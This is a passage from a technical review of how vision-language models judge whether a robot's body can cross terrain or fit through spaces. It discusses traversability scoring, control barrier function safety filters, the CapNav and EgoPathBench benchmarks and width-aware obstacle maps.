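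Guaman Castro and colleagues address the general worry about simulation by varying the terrain widely. They found that *F* needed a diverse mix of shapes to work in real places full of furniture and vegetation. Varied terrain helps with shapes the designers did not foresee, but it cannot supply an input that *F* lacks.

*F* describes one policy on one body, so a new controller needs new rollouts, and in principle so does a heavy parcel. The researchers reply that *F* is small and takes little compute to train, and that the large planner stays as it is. That answer suits a laboratory that owns its controller and has a simulator ready, but the owner of a commercial robot may have neither, and a software update could suddenly change the robot's limits. An engineer could make load an extra input to *F* and simulate a range of parcels, but *F* would then need the weight of whatever the robot was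 carrying.

*F* also cannot reject every path, so VAMOS follows one even if the best scores only 0.2. An engineer could add a minimum score below which the robot stays put, but the scores may not be true probabilities. Guaman Castro and colleagues credit *F*'s sharp distinctions partly to balanced training data, with as many failures as successes. Balancing preserves the order of the scores but changes their values. If nine in ten of the original attempts succeeded, a spot that the robot crosses nine times in ten would score only 0.5 after balancing. A minimum of 0.9 would then keep the robot away from ground it can nearly always cross. The engineer would first have to check the scores against fresh attempts, preferably with the real robot.

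## The view that safety should not rest on the model's judgement

Requiring a minimum score for *F* or putting a body profile in the prompt would still leave the robot's safety to a learned estimate. Other researchers accept that learned models will keep making mistakes and try to stop those mistakes from reaching the motors. In their view, a model may choose where the robot should go, but a separate program must decide whether each motion is allowed. This program, called a *safety filter*, uses measured distances to check commands against a stated condition, and changes or blocks any that would violate it.

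### Why a separate layer might be safer

When a VLM judges that a robot can get past an obstacle, nobody can tell why by reading its billions of parameters, and tests cover only a sample of the situations in which it might be wrong. But an engineer can read a short rule such as "keep the whole body at least 40 cm from the edge", and a mathematician can prove what follows from it.

The rule about the edge also stays the same when a company updates the model, though the company would still have to check that the new version heads for the right places. A filter can also reject every proposed path and stop the robot, which VAMOS cannot do.

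Speed is another reason. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that large models reason at about one cycle per second, so a robot walking at 1 m/s covers a metre between answers. A filter that only compares distances can run dozens of times a second. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) notes that researchers have already added such filters to VLAs for robot arms without changing the models.

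Some recent systems work without measured distances. The robot in *AgenticJevNav* (2026) searches for objects with an ordinary camera, and a reflex based on the camera image can block forward motion. Its developers acknowledge that the reflex provides "neither metric clearance nor validated physical safety".

### A speed limit that falls with distance

The usual mathematical tool for such a filter is the *control barrier function*. An engineer chooses a quantity, *h*, that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a robot that has to stay 0.4 m from a drop,

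*h* = distance to the drop − 0.4 m.

A robot 1.0 m from the drop has an *h* of 0.6 m.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. It implies that the robot stays safe if *h* never falls at the moment it reaches zero. But a robot that obeyed only this condition could run at the limit at full speed and would then have to stop dead. A rule that *h* may never fall would be too strict, because the robot could not approach the edge at all. The modern rule lets *h* fall, but no faster than a set rate, α, times its present value:

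rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*.

With α at 1 per second and *h* at 0.6 m, the robot may approach the drop at no more than 0.6 m/s. The cap falls as it gets closer:

| Distance to the drop | *h* | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0 | 0 |

If the robot always moves at the cap, *h* after *t* seconds is 0.6e^(−*t*), which is 0.22 m after one second and 0.03 m after three, and never reaches zero. If a shove leaves the robot 0.3 m from the drop, *h* is −0.1 m, and the rule requires the robot to back away at 0.1 m/s or more.

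The filter outputs the permitted command closest to the one it receives. If the planner commands 1.0 m/s towards the drop and 0.5 m/s along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the drop to 0.6 m/s and keeps the speed along it at 0.5 m/s. A command to approach at 0.4 m/s goes through unchanged.

Choosing α already requires knowledge of the body. A robot moving at the cap has to slow down at α times its speed, which is 0.6 m/s² at the start of this example. If α were 5 per second, the cap would be 3 m/s and the robot would have to brake at 15 m/s², about 1.5 times the acceleration due to gravity. Few robots' feet could grip the floor well enough to brake that hard.

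Real robots also follow commands imperfectly. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed robot still stays inside a somewhat larger region. Suppose α is 1 per second and the robot moves towards the drop up to 0.1 m/s faster than commanded. Then *h* can settle as low as −0.1 m, which leaves 0.3 m to the drop instead of 0.4 m. The required margin must be wide enough to cover that error.

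### From an instruction to a permitted motion

Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues at the University of Delaware built a filter of this kind for walking robots (*Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture*, 2026). They treat a model's output as a proposal that the lower layer must check before the robot moves.

A VLM receives the user's instruction and the current scene, and picks only a simple move, such as a turn of 15 to 45 degrees or a walk forward of 25 to 75 cm. Another program converts the move into a target position on the robot's map. If the target is less than 0.3 m from an obstacle, the program looks for a better one nearby, weighing its distance from the original target, the change of direction and the free space around it. If the VLM proposes walking into a table, the program can therefore choose a target beside the table instead.

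The robot's sensors supply a map that gives the distance from any point on the floor plan to the nearest obstacle surface. The body enters as a few circles fixed to the robot's outline, and each circle has its own *h*:

*h* = distance from the circle's centre to the nearest obstacle − the circle's radius.

If a circle has a radius of 0.25 m and its centre is 0.85 m from a wall, its *h* is 0.6 m. The circles move with the body, so the same check covers passing and turning in a corridor.

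The program checks the rule in steps of 0.05 seconds, and no *h* may fall by more than 5 per cent per step. If a circle's *h* is 0.6 m, it can fall by at most 0.03 m per step, or 0.6 m/s, the same cap as for the robot near the drop.

To find a motion that obeys the rule, the planner samples 200 candidate motions in each of ten rounds and predicts where each would take the robot over the next 2.5 seconds. It ranks them by progress towards the target, ease of motion and clearance. It picks the best-ranked candidate that satisfies the rule for every circle at every predicted step, sends only its first command, and starts again. If no candidate passes, it commands the robot to stand still.

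### What the guarantee assumes

Kulkarni and colleagues prove that if every *h* starts at zero or above, it stays there. Each step keeps at least 95 per cent of a number that is not negative, so after *k* steps at least 0.95^*k* of the original value remains. The proof has five assumptions:

1. The robot moves exactly as commanded.
2. The circles cover the body, and the map shows the obstacles correctly.
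3. A safe fallback command exists at every moment.
4. The controller sends only commands that pass the check, or the fallback.
5. The robot starts clear of obstacles.

An engineer can ensure that the last two assumptions hold. Standing still meets the third assumption as long as nothing else moves, but a person can walk into a stationary robot, and the researchers leave moving obstacles to future work. The command to stand still keeps the motors on, so it avoids the fall that cutting the power could cause. However, the theorem covers only the robot's position on a floor plan and does not guarantee that the robot will keep its balance.

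The first two assumptions never hold exactly. Legged robots sway and respond late. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their proof leaves out delays, tracking errors, errors in the robot's position estimate, and obstacles its sensors have not detected. A map of obstacle surfaces also doesn't automatically include drops, since a drop has no surface in the robot's way. Some other program would have to mark the edge at the top of a staircase.

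### Trials on a humanoid and a quadruped

The researchers tested the system on a Unitree G1, a humanoid, and a Ghost Robotics Vision 60, a large quadruped. On the G1, they used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and NaVILA, a navigation model for legged robots, as the language component. In the trials below, the planner without the barrier rule still penalised predicted collisions, but could accept one if the progress outweighed the penalty.

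| Trial | Collisions without the rule | Collisions with it | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1, fixed obstacle | 80% | 0% | 15% | 40% |
| G1, sudden obstacle | 100% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| G1, simple instructions | 33% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| G1, complex instructions | 50% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Vision 60, simple instructions | 67% | 20% | 47% | 73% |
| Vision 60, complex instructions | 91% | 8% | 46% | 54% |

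In the first two rows, success means finishing the task without a collision, and each version of the planner had 20 runs. In the other rows, success means finishing the task whether or not the robot hit something. Each version had 75 runs on the G1, counting simple and complex instructions together.

The drop from 16 collisions in 20 runs to none is far too large to be due to chance. However, the count includes runs in which the robot only crossed a set boundary around an obstacle, so it measures nearly what the rule controls. The G1 completed as many of the longer instructions with the rule as without it, so the rule did not prevent collisions on those instructions just by making the robot refuse more tasks.

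With Claude as the underlying model and the fixed obstacle in place, the robot reached the target object in four of five runs without the rule and in none of five with it. Kulkarni and colleagues use these runs to illustrate that finishing a task depends on the underlying model. But the model was the same in both conditions, so the rule itself may have kept the robot from getting past the obstacle. With so few runs, the difference could also be due to chance.

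The remaining Vision 60 collisions mostly involved thin wires, table edges, narrow poles and blind spots of the robot's older laser scanner. The map was wrong or incomplete in these places, so the second assumption failed.

In a final trial in a 12 by 12 m space, the G1 collided in all 60 runs without the lower layer and in none of 60 with it. But the researchers switched off all local planning and obstacle avoidance in the runs without the layer, so the comparison shows that a robot needs some such layer, not that it needs a barrier function. Having no collisions in 60 runs is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 5 per cent. The researchers report only collisions for this trial, not how many tasks the robot completed.

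### What clearance does not measure

A flat slab of wet cement looks like open floor in a laser scan. No obstacle is near, so every *h* is large and the filter lets the robot walk onto the slab at full speed. The robot can also obey the rule and still hit a glass wall that is missing from the map.

The filter does not account for a heavy load either. A parcel on the robot's back does not change the robot's circles unless it sticks out, so the filter permits the same motions even if the robot would now tip over. It also cannot stop the robot's arms from trying to lift something too heavy.

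A filter based on clearance also treats a doorway as safe to stand in, even if it is the fire exit. In Chicago, several delivery robots leaving their station rerouted at the same time and clustered on a sidewalk, according to ABC13 Houston's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The report mentions no collision. In Arizona, a delivery robot stopped in the middle of an armed police operation and stayed until it was over, so officers had to change their plan for entering a house. The robot's owners said it had behaved as designed, according to Mediafax's *Un robot de livrări a refuzat să părăsească zona*.

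Stopping can also be dangerous for the robot. In January 2026, a train in Miami destroyed a delivery robot that had been on the track for about 15 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Uber Eats delivery robot stuck on track loses high-speed stand-off with train*. The company blamed a hardware failure, so a filter might not have been able to move it. But a filter that falls back on standing still would leave even a working robot on the track if it had no rule about railway tracks.

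Judging terrain by its geometry alone can also rule out ground that a robot could cross. In a field test in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), a planner that used only the shape of the ground treated grass and a bush as impassable and found no route, although the vehicle could have driven through both.

### Adding the missing constraints

Supporters of safety filters can reply that each hazard the filter misses only needs its own *h*. A filter can check many constraints at once, and researchers have begun to add constraints that are not based on clearance.

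In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), Brunke, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify safety constraints for a robot arm in Munich and a filter to enforce them. Their program prompts GPT-4o to judge whether it would be unsafe to hold a given object above, under or around each thing in the scene. If the answer for a cup of water above a laptop is yes, the program marks the space over the laptop as forbidden and gives it a barrier function, *h*, which the filter enforces. In one scene with a cup of water, a filter that checked only geometry violated such constraints in 65 per cent of time steps. The new filter did not violate them in any scene.

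That zero shows that the filter enforced its list, but not that the list was right. On a separate set of more than 50 constraints, GPT-4o proposed 99 per cent of the constraints it should have, but only 60 per cent of its proposals were correct. It therefore missed few dangers but forbade many harmless motions. Brunke and colleagues leave constraints on "blocking" to future work, so their filter would not stop a robot from blocking a fire exit.

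A person can supply the constraint instead, though they have to notice the hazard first. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a system in which a user might tell a wheeled robot not to go under the standing desk. GPT-4o turns the instruction into a distance or speed limit, and a vision model finds the desk. GPT-4o got the limits right in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the rest. With vague warnings such as "be extra careful near stairs", the robot kept to the resulting limits in all ten simulated runs but reached its goal in only six. Feng and colleagues warn that missing an object produces the wrong limits and that marking too large an area can freeze the robot.

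*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) limits the effect of a VLM's mistakes. The VLM rates how strongly a wheeled robot should yield to whatever is in view, and a higher rating lowers α, which controls how aggressively the robot may approach obstacles. Measured distance and speed set the highest α allowed, so a bad rating cannot push α past that limit. In simulation, the robot left 0.405 m more room around a person than around a harmless object of the same modelled size. When a person in a cluttered scene suddenly started walking, the robot avoided contact in every trial, while three controllers without the VLM hit the person every time. But α affects only how the robot approaches obstacles on its map, so this method would not keep it off wet cement that isn't mapped as an obstacle.

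For the cement, an engineer could write

*h* = pressure the surface can bear − pressure under the robot's foot.

The second term is easy to calculate. A quadruped that weighs 58 kg with its parcel and trots on two feet at a time puts about 284 newtons on each of those two feet. If each foot touches 20 cm² of ground, the pressure is 142 kilopascals (kPa).

The first term has to come from an estimate of what the slab will bear. If a VLM mistakes the wet cement for hard concrete and the program enters 20,000 kPa, *h* is large and positive and the filter lets the robot walk on. If the cement really bears only 20 kPa, the true *h* is −122 kPa and the robot sinks. The calculation is correct, but the estimate it uses is wrong. Writing safety as a constraint therefore still requires an affordance judgement about whether this ground can hold this robot.

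The robot could estimate the surface from its own experience. *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (Bricarello, Soares and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that predicts from camera images how a quadruped's feet will slip and load the ground, trained on measurements from earlier footsteps. It gave foam a lower traversability score than the laboratory floor. The system also lowers the score where the network is uncertain, which should help with unfamiliar surfaces. A robot that refused all unfamiliar ground might avoid the cement, but it would also refuse a new carpet. The estimate is also learned, like *F*.

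Some researchers let a network learn the safety condition itself. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that learns from camera images to prevent failures that are hard to express as distances. But the camera may not show the danger in time. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) includes a simulated vehicle that can overheat while it looks normal and only appears burnt after it leaves the hot area. A filter trained on those images could learn to prevent the burnt appearance rather than the overheating.

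Engineers can calibrate a learned filter to let through only a chosen share of hazardous actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three filters on a task where a pushed ball can hit a wall or a block. All three let through about the chosen share of hazards, but one refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. If an engineer chose 5 per cent, each filter would still allow about one hazardous action in twenty.

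## Do models misunderstand the body or mismeasure the space?

A filter needs accurate estimates, and a body profile helps only if the model applies it to what the camera records. When a VLM sends a robot towards a gap that is too narrow, it may have failed to account for the robot's width or misjudged the width of the gap. Clearer profiles or training on more bodies might fix the first problem, while a depth sensor might fix the second.

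The fullest evidence on this question comes from CapNav, which Su and colleagues presented in June 2026 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. They scored 13 models and inspected 1,500 answers to find out what had gone wrong.

### A tour, a list of places and a body

Each CapNav question gives the model a video tour of a building, a list of places in it, a body profile and a task. The researchers made the videos by steering a virtual camera through three-dimensional scans at a height of 1.5 m, and the average tour lasts 160 seconds. The list has about 14 entries, such as "Master bedroom foyer". It does not include the connections between places, so the model has to work out the floor plan from the video.

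The model must determine whether this body can complete the task. If so, it lists the places along a route. If not, it names the link that blocks the way and gives a reason. In Su and colleagues' example, the humanoid has to get from a dark sofa in the main living space to a white sofa in the first-floor living room. It cannot use the stairs but can operate the lift, so the correct route is main living space, lift, first-floor living room.

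The profiles contain the following values:

| Body | Width and length | Height | Highest single obstacle | Stairs | Lift | Doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.6 m across | 1.7 m | 30 cm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wheelchair user | 0.7 × 1.0 m | 1.2 m | 1.3 cm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Humanoid | 0.9 × 0.9 m | 1.5 m | 40 cm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quadruped | 0.5 × 1.1 m | 0.7 m | 30 cm | Yes | No | No |
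| Sweeping robot | 0.4 m across | 0.15 m | 2 cm | No | No | No |

Some of these entries are odd. The humanoid can step over a 40 cm obstacle, more than twice the height of an ordinary stair riser, yet its profile stipulates that it "cannot go up stairs". No model could derive that restriction from the other numbers. The profile also describes the humanoid as about the size of a human, although it is 90 cm wide and would not fit through many interior doors. A model that relied on the description and overlooked the width would send the robot through doors that are too narrow for it. The quadruped's description uses the name Atlas, which is the name of Boston Dynamics' humanoid.

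Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the tasks from the same videos and lists, and the researchers checked them. There are 473 tasks across the 45 buildings, each asked about five bodies, for a total of 2,365 questions, though the released version has 2,330. The correct answers come from human annotators, who marked whether each body could pass each link. They checked every route that visits no place twice and recorded a reason for each blockage. Of their 5,075 marks, 1,130 were for links the body could not pass.

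### The scores

CapNav has four measures:

1. *Feasibility* is an F1 score for the yes-or-no answers. It combines precision, the share of yes answers that are correct, with recall, the share of feasible tasks that get a yes: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
2. *Path validity* is the share of routes that start and end in the right places, use only connections that exist, and never repeat a place.
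3. *Route traversability* applies to yes answers with a valid route. It is the share of links on the route that this body can pass.
4. *Reasoning validity* applies to no answers. It is the share whose stated reason matches the annotators' reason, as judged by another language model. The judge's verdict agreed with a person's in 89 per cent of 300 checks.

The overall CapNav score is the plain average of the four. Su and colleagues tested each model with up to four amounts of video and published its best result, so the figures slightly overstate every model's performance.

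| Model | Feasibility | Path validity | Traversability | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.3 | 73.0 | 79.2 | 32.3 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 86.9 | 67.9 | 75.9 | 34.8 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.2 | 65.1 | 69.0 | 38.0 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 43.4 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 55.9 |
| Spatial-MLLM | 75.3 | 5.0 | 10.2 | none | 30.2 |

A program that moved at random between connected places scored 29.4. Spatial-MLLM, a small model built for spatial reasoning, scored barely higher.

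People averaged 60.6, below the best models. The comparison is weak because only four people took part, with 20 tasks each, and their scores ranged from 49 to 75. They also had to answer in the models' format, from a video and a list of room names, so their scores reflect the awkwardness of that format more than their ability to tell which doorways they fit through.

Averaged over all models and settings, the score was 57.8 for the adult and 39.1 for the humanoid. Su and colleagues conclude that performance falls as a body's constraints tighten. The other three bodies fit this pattern less well. Their averages, calculated the same way, were 51.8 for the sweeping robot, 51.3 for the wheelchair user and 50.7 for the quadruped. The quadruped can complete 97 per cent of the tasks, about twice the wheelchair user's share, but models score no higher for it.

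### How far a program could get without considering the body

The measures need testing before anyone treats their scores as evidence of how well models understand a robot's body. Route traversability, for example, gives partial credit to routes the robot cannot complete. A five-link route with one link the robot cannot pass still scores 4/5, or 0.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.79 therefore does not mean that 79 per cent of its routes were usable.

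Feasibility rewards optimism. Averaged over the five bodies, 64.8 per cent of the tasks are feasible. A program that always answered yes would have a precision of 0.648 and a recall of 1, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.648 × 1 / (0.648 + 1) ≈ 0.79.

Computing F1 for each body separately and then averaging gives 0.74, because the same program scores 1.00 for the adult but only 0.36 for the humanoid. The published table has 18 rows, since some models appear both with and without a reasoning mode. The feasibility score is below the pooled figure (0.786 before rounding) in 12 rows, and below 0.74 in five of those. GPT-5 Pro's 0.87 is higher than both figures, so its answers contain real information about what is feasible, but its margin over them is far smaller than the raw score suggests.

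The overall score has a similar weakness. Spatial-MLLM has no reasoning score, and its overall score of 30.2 is the average of the other three measures. A program with completely accurate floor plans that ignored the body profile and always answered yes would score 79 for feasibility and 100 for path validity. It would score roughly 78 for traversability if the links on its routes were passable about as often as links in general. Its average would then be about 85, some 18 points above the best model tested.

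The same rule affects the comparison between bodies. Every task is feasible for the adult, so a "no" answer can never have a correct reason. If reasoning counted as zero in these cases, no model could score above 75 for the adult, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.0. At least some of the adult's scores must therefore exclude the reasoning measure, which lowered the humanoid's scores. Without that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score would rise from 67.2 to 78.8. Some of the gap between the adult and the humanoid probably comes from the scoring, so the overall scores alone cannot show whether models misunderstand bodies.

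### What went wrong in 1,500 answers

The error counts are better evidence. Su and colleagues used Gemini 3 to look for recurring mistakes in 1,000 answers, then refined its list by hand into four categories. They sampled another 1,500 answers from ten model settings, displayed the routes inside the scanned buildings, and counted each type of error.

| Error | Answers | Share of the 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
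| The route joins places that do not connect, or starts or ends in the wrong place | 659 | 44% |
| The model reports an obstacle that is not there | 418 | 28% |
| The model overlooks a size limit that blocks the body | 191 | 13% |
| The reasoning contradicts the body profile | 10 | 0.7% |

On these figures, models hardly ever misread the profile. All ten contradictions came from smaller open models such as MiMo-VL 7B. This supports part of the view that a description of the body is enough, since even fairly weak models can repeat that a wheelchair user cannot climb stairs and reason from that.

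But checking for contradictions with the robot's profile catches only some misunderstandings. Suppose the task is for the 90 cm wide humanoid and a doorway is 80 cm wide. One model writes that the doorway is about a metre wide, so the robot fits. That model has mismeasured the gap. Another writes only that the robot goes through the doorway. It never compared the gap with the body, so its answer contradicts nothing in the profile. Both answers would fall among the 191 overlooked limits. Su and colleagues call this category "dimension neglect", which suggests a failure to compare, but their count does not separate the two faults.

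An engineer could tell whether a model misunderstands the body or mismeasures the space by asking for the doorway's width in centimetres before asking whether the robot fits. Miki and colleagues did this with stair risers, and the newer Gemini models accepted some steps above the limit even though their height estimates were close. CapNav has no such question about doorway width.

Most of the errors were about the route rather than the robot's body. If a model's route uses a connection between the kitchen and the garage that doesn't exist, the error is about the building, whichever robot is travelling. Some of these 659 routes may be less bad, because leaving out an intermediate place also makes a route invalid. In the example with the two sofas, a model that listed the two living rooms but left out the lift would fail on path validity, though a person reading its explanation might still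 understand the plan.

The imagined obstacles were typically closed doors or severe clutter. In these cases the model has misperceived the space, though not necessarily by mismeasuring it, and how much the error matters depends on the robot's body. The humanoid can open a closed door, but the quadruped and the sweeping robot can't, so an imaginary one stops them. This may be why models do so poorly with the quadruped, for which nearly every task is feasible and nearly every refusal is therefore wrong. If so, those models are applying the robot's profile correctly but mistaking an open door for a closed one.

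The ten settings included weak models, which probably inflates the count of layout errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a valid path 73 per cent of the time, and Spatial-MLLM 5 per cent. For the best models, layout errors must make up less of the total than the pooled counts suggest, and size errors may make up more.

### Stairs, narrow gaps and room to turn

Su and colleagues also sorted the blocked tasks by what blocked them. Stairs were involved in 520 questions, narrow passages in 438, door sills or changes in floor height in 82, and a lack of turning space in 28. Some questions involved more than one. A model got credit only if it answered no and gave a suitable reason.

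Every model did markedly better on stairs and sills than on narrow passages and turning space. The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that all models "fail to detect" blockages due to clearance. The gap in performance does not establish complete failure, though it is striking that every model has the same weakness.

The likely explanation is that stairs require no measurement. The model has to recognise the staircase and look up a yes-or-no entry in the profile. Recognition is nearly enough for sills too, because the profile limits of 1.3 cm for the wheelchair user and 2 cm for the sweeping robot are so low that almost any sill visible in a video exceeds them. For a narrow passage, however, the model has to estimate the passage's width from video, find the body's width in the profile and compare the two.

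The profile gives the wheelchair's width and length but not its turning circle, so a model has to calculate that to judge whether the wheelchair can turn round. The circle is as wide as the wheelchair's diagonal, √(0.7² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.22 m. The quadruped is narrower but longer, and its turning circle is almost the same width, 1.21 m. A model can therefore measure a 1.1 m hallway correctly and still be wrong about whether the quadruped can turn round in it. However, with only 28 questions, CapNav provides little evidence about turning.

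*Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) illustrates the turning problem with two runs on a real robot that had the same start, instruction, doorway and target. In the successful run, the agent drove completely through the doorway before turning. In the other, it turned while the part of the robot behind the camera was still in the doorway, and the rear caught the edge of the wall. The agent had identified the doorway and followed the instruction, but it had not allowed for the part of the robot it could not see. In another run, the robot got caught in a kitchen doorway, and the agent attributed the blockage to its unseen rear and freed itself with small pivots. So the model could reason about the hidden part of the robot, at least after a collision.

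The contrast between stairs and gaps also limits what CapNav can show about models' understanding of bodies. The humanoid's profile rules out stairs, so a correct answer about stairs shows that the model applied a stated rule, not that it could work out from leg length and step height which stairs a body can climb. A model with no physical understanding of bodies could do well on most of the stair questions.

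The wording of the prompt may also affect the answers. The prompt instructs the model to try at least two alternatives after a failed route before answering no. This is sensible in a building with several routes, but it may bias an uncertain model towards answering yes. The prompt also states that the descriptions of places include details such as the width of passages, but the entries in the published example are only room names, with no widths.

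### Reasoning, more frames and fine-tuning

Three changes raised the scores. One was switching on a model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. This added 6.9 points on average over nine matched comparisons, but it also lengthened the average wait from 15 seconds to 124. A robot could wait that long while choosing a route before setting off, but hardly while standing in a doorway.

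Five models appear in the published table both with and without reasoning. On average, reasoning raised their path validity by 10.6 points and their traversability by 6.6, but their feasibility score by only 1.6, and feasibility fell for two of the five. Reasoning seems to help a model piece together a floor plan from a video more than it helps the model decide whether a given body can make the trip.

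Using more frames per video tour helped some models. Su and colleagues tried 16, 32 and 64 frames per tour, and one frame per second, which averaged 163 frames. With 16 frames, a 160-second tour provides one frame every ten seconds, so the model may never get a clear view of a doorway that the camera passes in two seconds. The gains were larger for strong models, notably Gemini, and small or negligible for weak ones. Extra frames also led some models to report more false obstacles, as harmless objects appeared from more angles.

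The third change was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the task. The researchers used their maps of the buildings to expand the questions from about 2,000 to 13,000 and trained Qwen3-VL-8B on them for one pass. Its score rose from 45.3 to 55.2, and it mentioned dimensions more often. But its reasoning validity fell from 0.30 to 0.25, and it frequently called narrow passages blocked when the robot could have passed. The training had partly replaced the error of calling blocked passages passable with the opposite error, which has different consequences.

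The ten-point gain is less impressive next to the main results, where the same model scored 55.9 with no extra training under its best video setting. The test conditions differ, so that score does not disprove the gain, but it makes it hard to say how much the training added. Su and colleagues present the training experiment as a pilot. They plan to try giving the model depth estimates or maps, which would address the measuring problem more directly than more examples of right and wrong answers.

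### Newer models with and without a body

Su and colleagues ran their tests in November 2025. Several generations of models have appeared since, but as of June 2026 the project page listed no scores for newer models. The closest substitute is *EgoPathBench* (Zhao, Chen and Yang, 2026), which tested ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, on a different benchmark.

EgoPathBench shows the model one picture of a room from a robot's viewpoint, with numbered spots marked on it. In one task, the model picks out the spots where something could stand. In another, it lists the spots along a route to a named object, and a program checks every leg of that route against a 3D scan. Each task comes in two versions with the same picture. One treats the traveller as a point, and the other treats it as a robot 0.6 m in diameter. The prompt states this diameter.

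For spots, the table below gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on usable and unusable spots, so guessing would give 50. For routes, it gives the percentage that reached the goal legally.

| Model | Spots, no width | Spots, 0.6 m robot | Routes, no width | Routes, 0.6 m robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.1 | 75.1 | 41.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 72.7 | 35.9 | 2.9 |
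| GPT-5.5 | 74.1 | 77.3 | 31.1 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.9 | 73.5 | 21.0 | 1.6 |

Adding the robot's body made only a modest difference to judgements about single spots, and GPT-5.5 improved slightly. For whole routes, it cut Astra's success rate to a quarter and left the other three models close to zero. If these models could not understand "0.6 m in diameter", or could not judge distances in a picture at all, they should have done much worse on single spots.

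Compounding errors explain only part of the collapse. A model that judges each leg correctly three times in four would get a four-leg route right only 0.75⁴ ≈ 32 per cent of the time. But Zhao and colleagues also asked Astra separately about the individual legs of its own routes. Even where it judged those legs correctly, most of the complete routes failed because they lost clearance somewhere along the way or did not stop at the goal. The model could make the relevant judgements but did not use them consistently when planning.

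The size of the drop calls for some caution because the researchers deliberately chose hard scenes, including ones where the robot's width changes the answer, and the area that counts as reaching the goal differs between the two versions. The scenes contain no stairs, so the benchmark covers only clearance, the half of CapNav's contrast that models find difficult. Still, the results show that newer models continue to have trouble with clearance.

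Training helped more here than in CapNav. Fine-tuning on 31,852 examples raised the overall benchmark score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, from 3.9 to 38.9, above Astra's 35.6. The same procedure produced the training examples and the test questions, so some of that gain may come from familiarity with numbered spots and the answer format. Still, a model of that size could hardly have improved so much if a single picture contained too little information to judge clearance.

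*VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing that models misunderstand the body. It keeps the scene, start, goal and obstacles fixed and changes only the traveller, which can be a humanoid, a quadruped, a drone, a blind or visually impaired person, or a wheelchair user. Annotators labelled each route as passable, passable with a detour, high-risk or blocked. For instance, a low barrier requires a detour for the two walking robots, is high-risk for a blind person and blocks a wheelchair. The paper reports that models often fail to adjust consistently to the traveller, both in which obstacles they treat as relevant and in how cautious they are.

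This finding is compatible with CapNav's count of only ten contradictions in 1,500 answers, because a model can avoid contradicting a profile and still give much the same answer for everyone. Applying the "high-risk" label also requires judging how much danger is acceptable for a particular person, which is neither a fact about the body nor a measurement of the space.

### Supplying the measurement or the answer

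If the main difficulty is comparing a gap with a body, a program could do the comparison before the model is involved. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PASS-VLN*, built a navigation model that works this way. A depth camera supplies a small overhead map of the obstacles around the robot, and the program widens every obstacle sideways by half the robot's width plus a safety margin:

cells added on each side = (body width / 2 + margin) / cell size, rounded up.

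In an invented example with 5 cm cells and a 5 cm margin, the program adds 8 cells to the frame on each side of a doorway for a robot 70 cm wide, and 6 cells for one 50 cm wide. A 75 cm doorway is 15 cells across, so it closes completely for the wider robot and keeps a gap of 3 cells for the narrower one. The network never has to compare two lengths, because a passage that is too narrow appears on its map as a wall. The same network can handle a new width without retraining, since only the map changes.

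Zou and colleagues compared this with a robot that received the correct answer from the simulator about whether the passage ahead was wide enough for its body, so it could neither misunderstand the body nor mismeasure the gap. The steering code, however, moved the robot as though it were only 10 cm wide. They tested both on the same routes and commands, changing only the width of the body.

| Body width | No collision, given the correct answer | No collision, given the widened map |
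|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| 0.35 m | 83.7% | 90.6% |
| 0.50 m | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| 0.70 m | 47.3% | 86.0% |

These figures are for commands that described the route in detail. At 0.70 m, the robot with the correct answer about whether it could get through finished in the right place 84.4 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the one with the widened map (81.4 per cent). But it hit something on more than half of its runs.

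Steering as if the robot were 10 cm wide is an extreme choice, and a program trained for a wider body would probably have collided less. Even so, the comparison shows a limit of yes-or-no questions like CapNav's. A 70 cm robot can pass through a 75 cm doorway only if it approaches almost straight and stays within 2.5 cm of the centre line, so even after judging that the robot fits, a planner has to account for its width when choosing the path.

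## Can models mark in an image where a given body should go?

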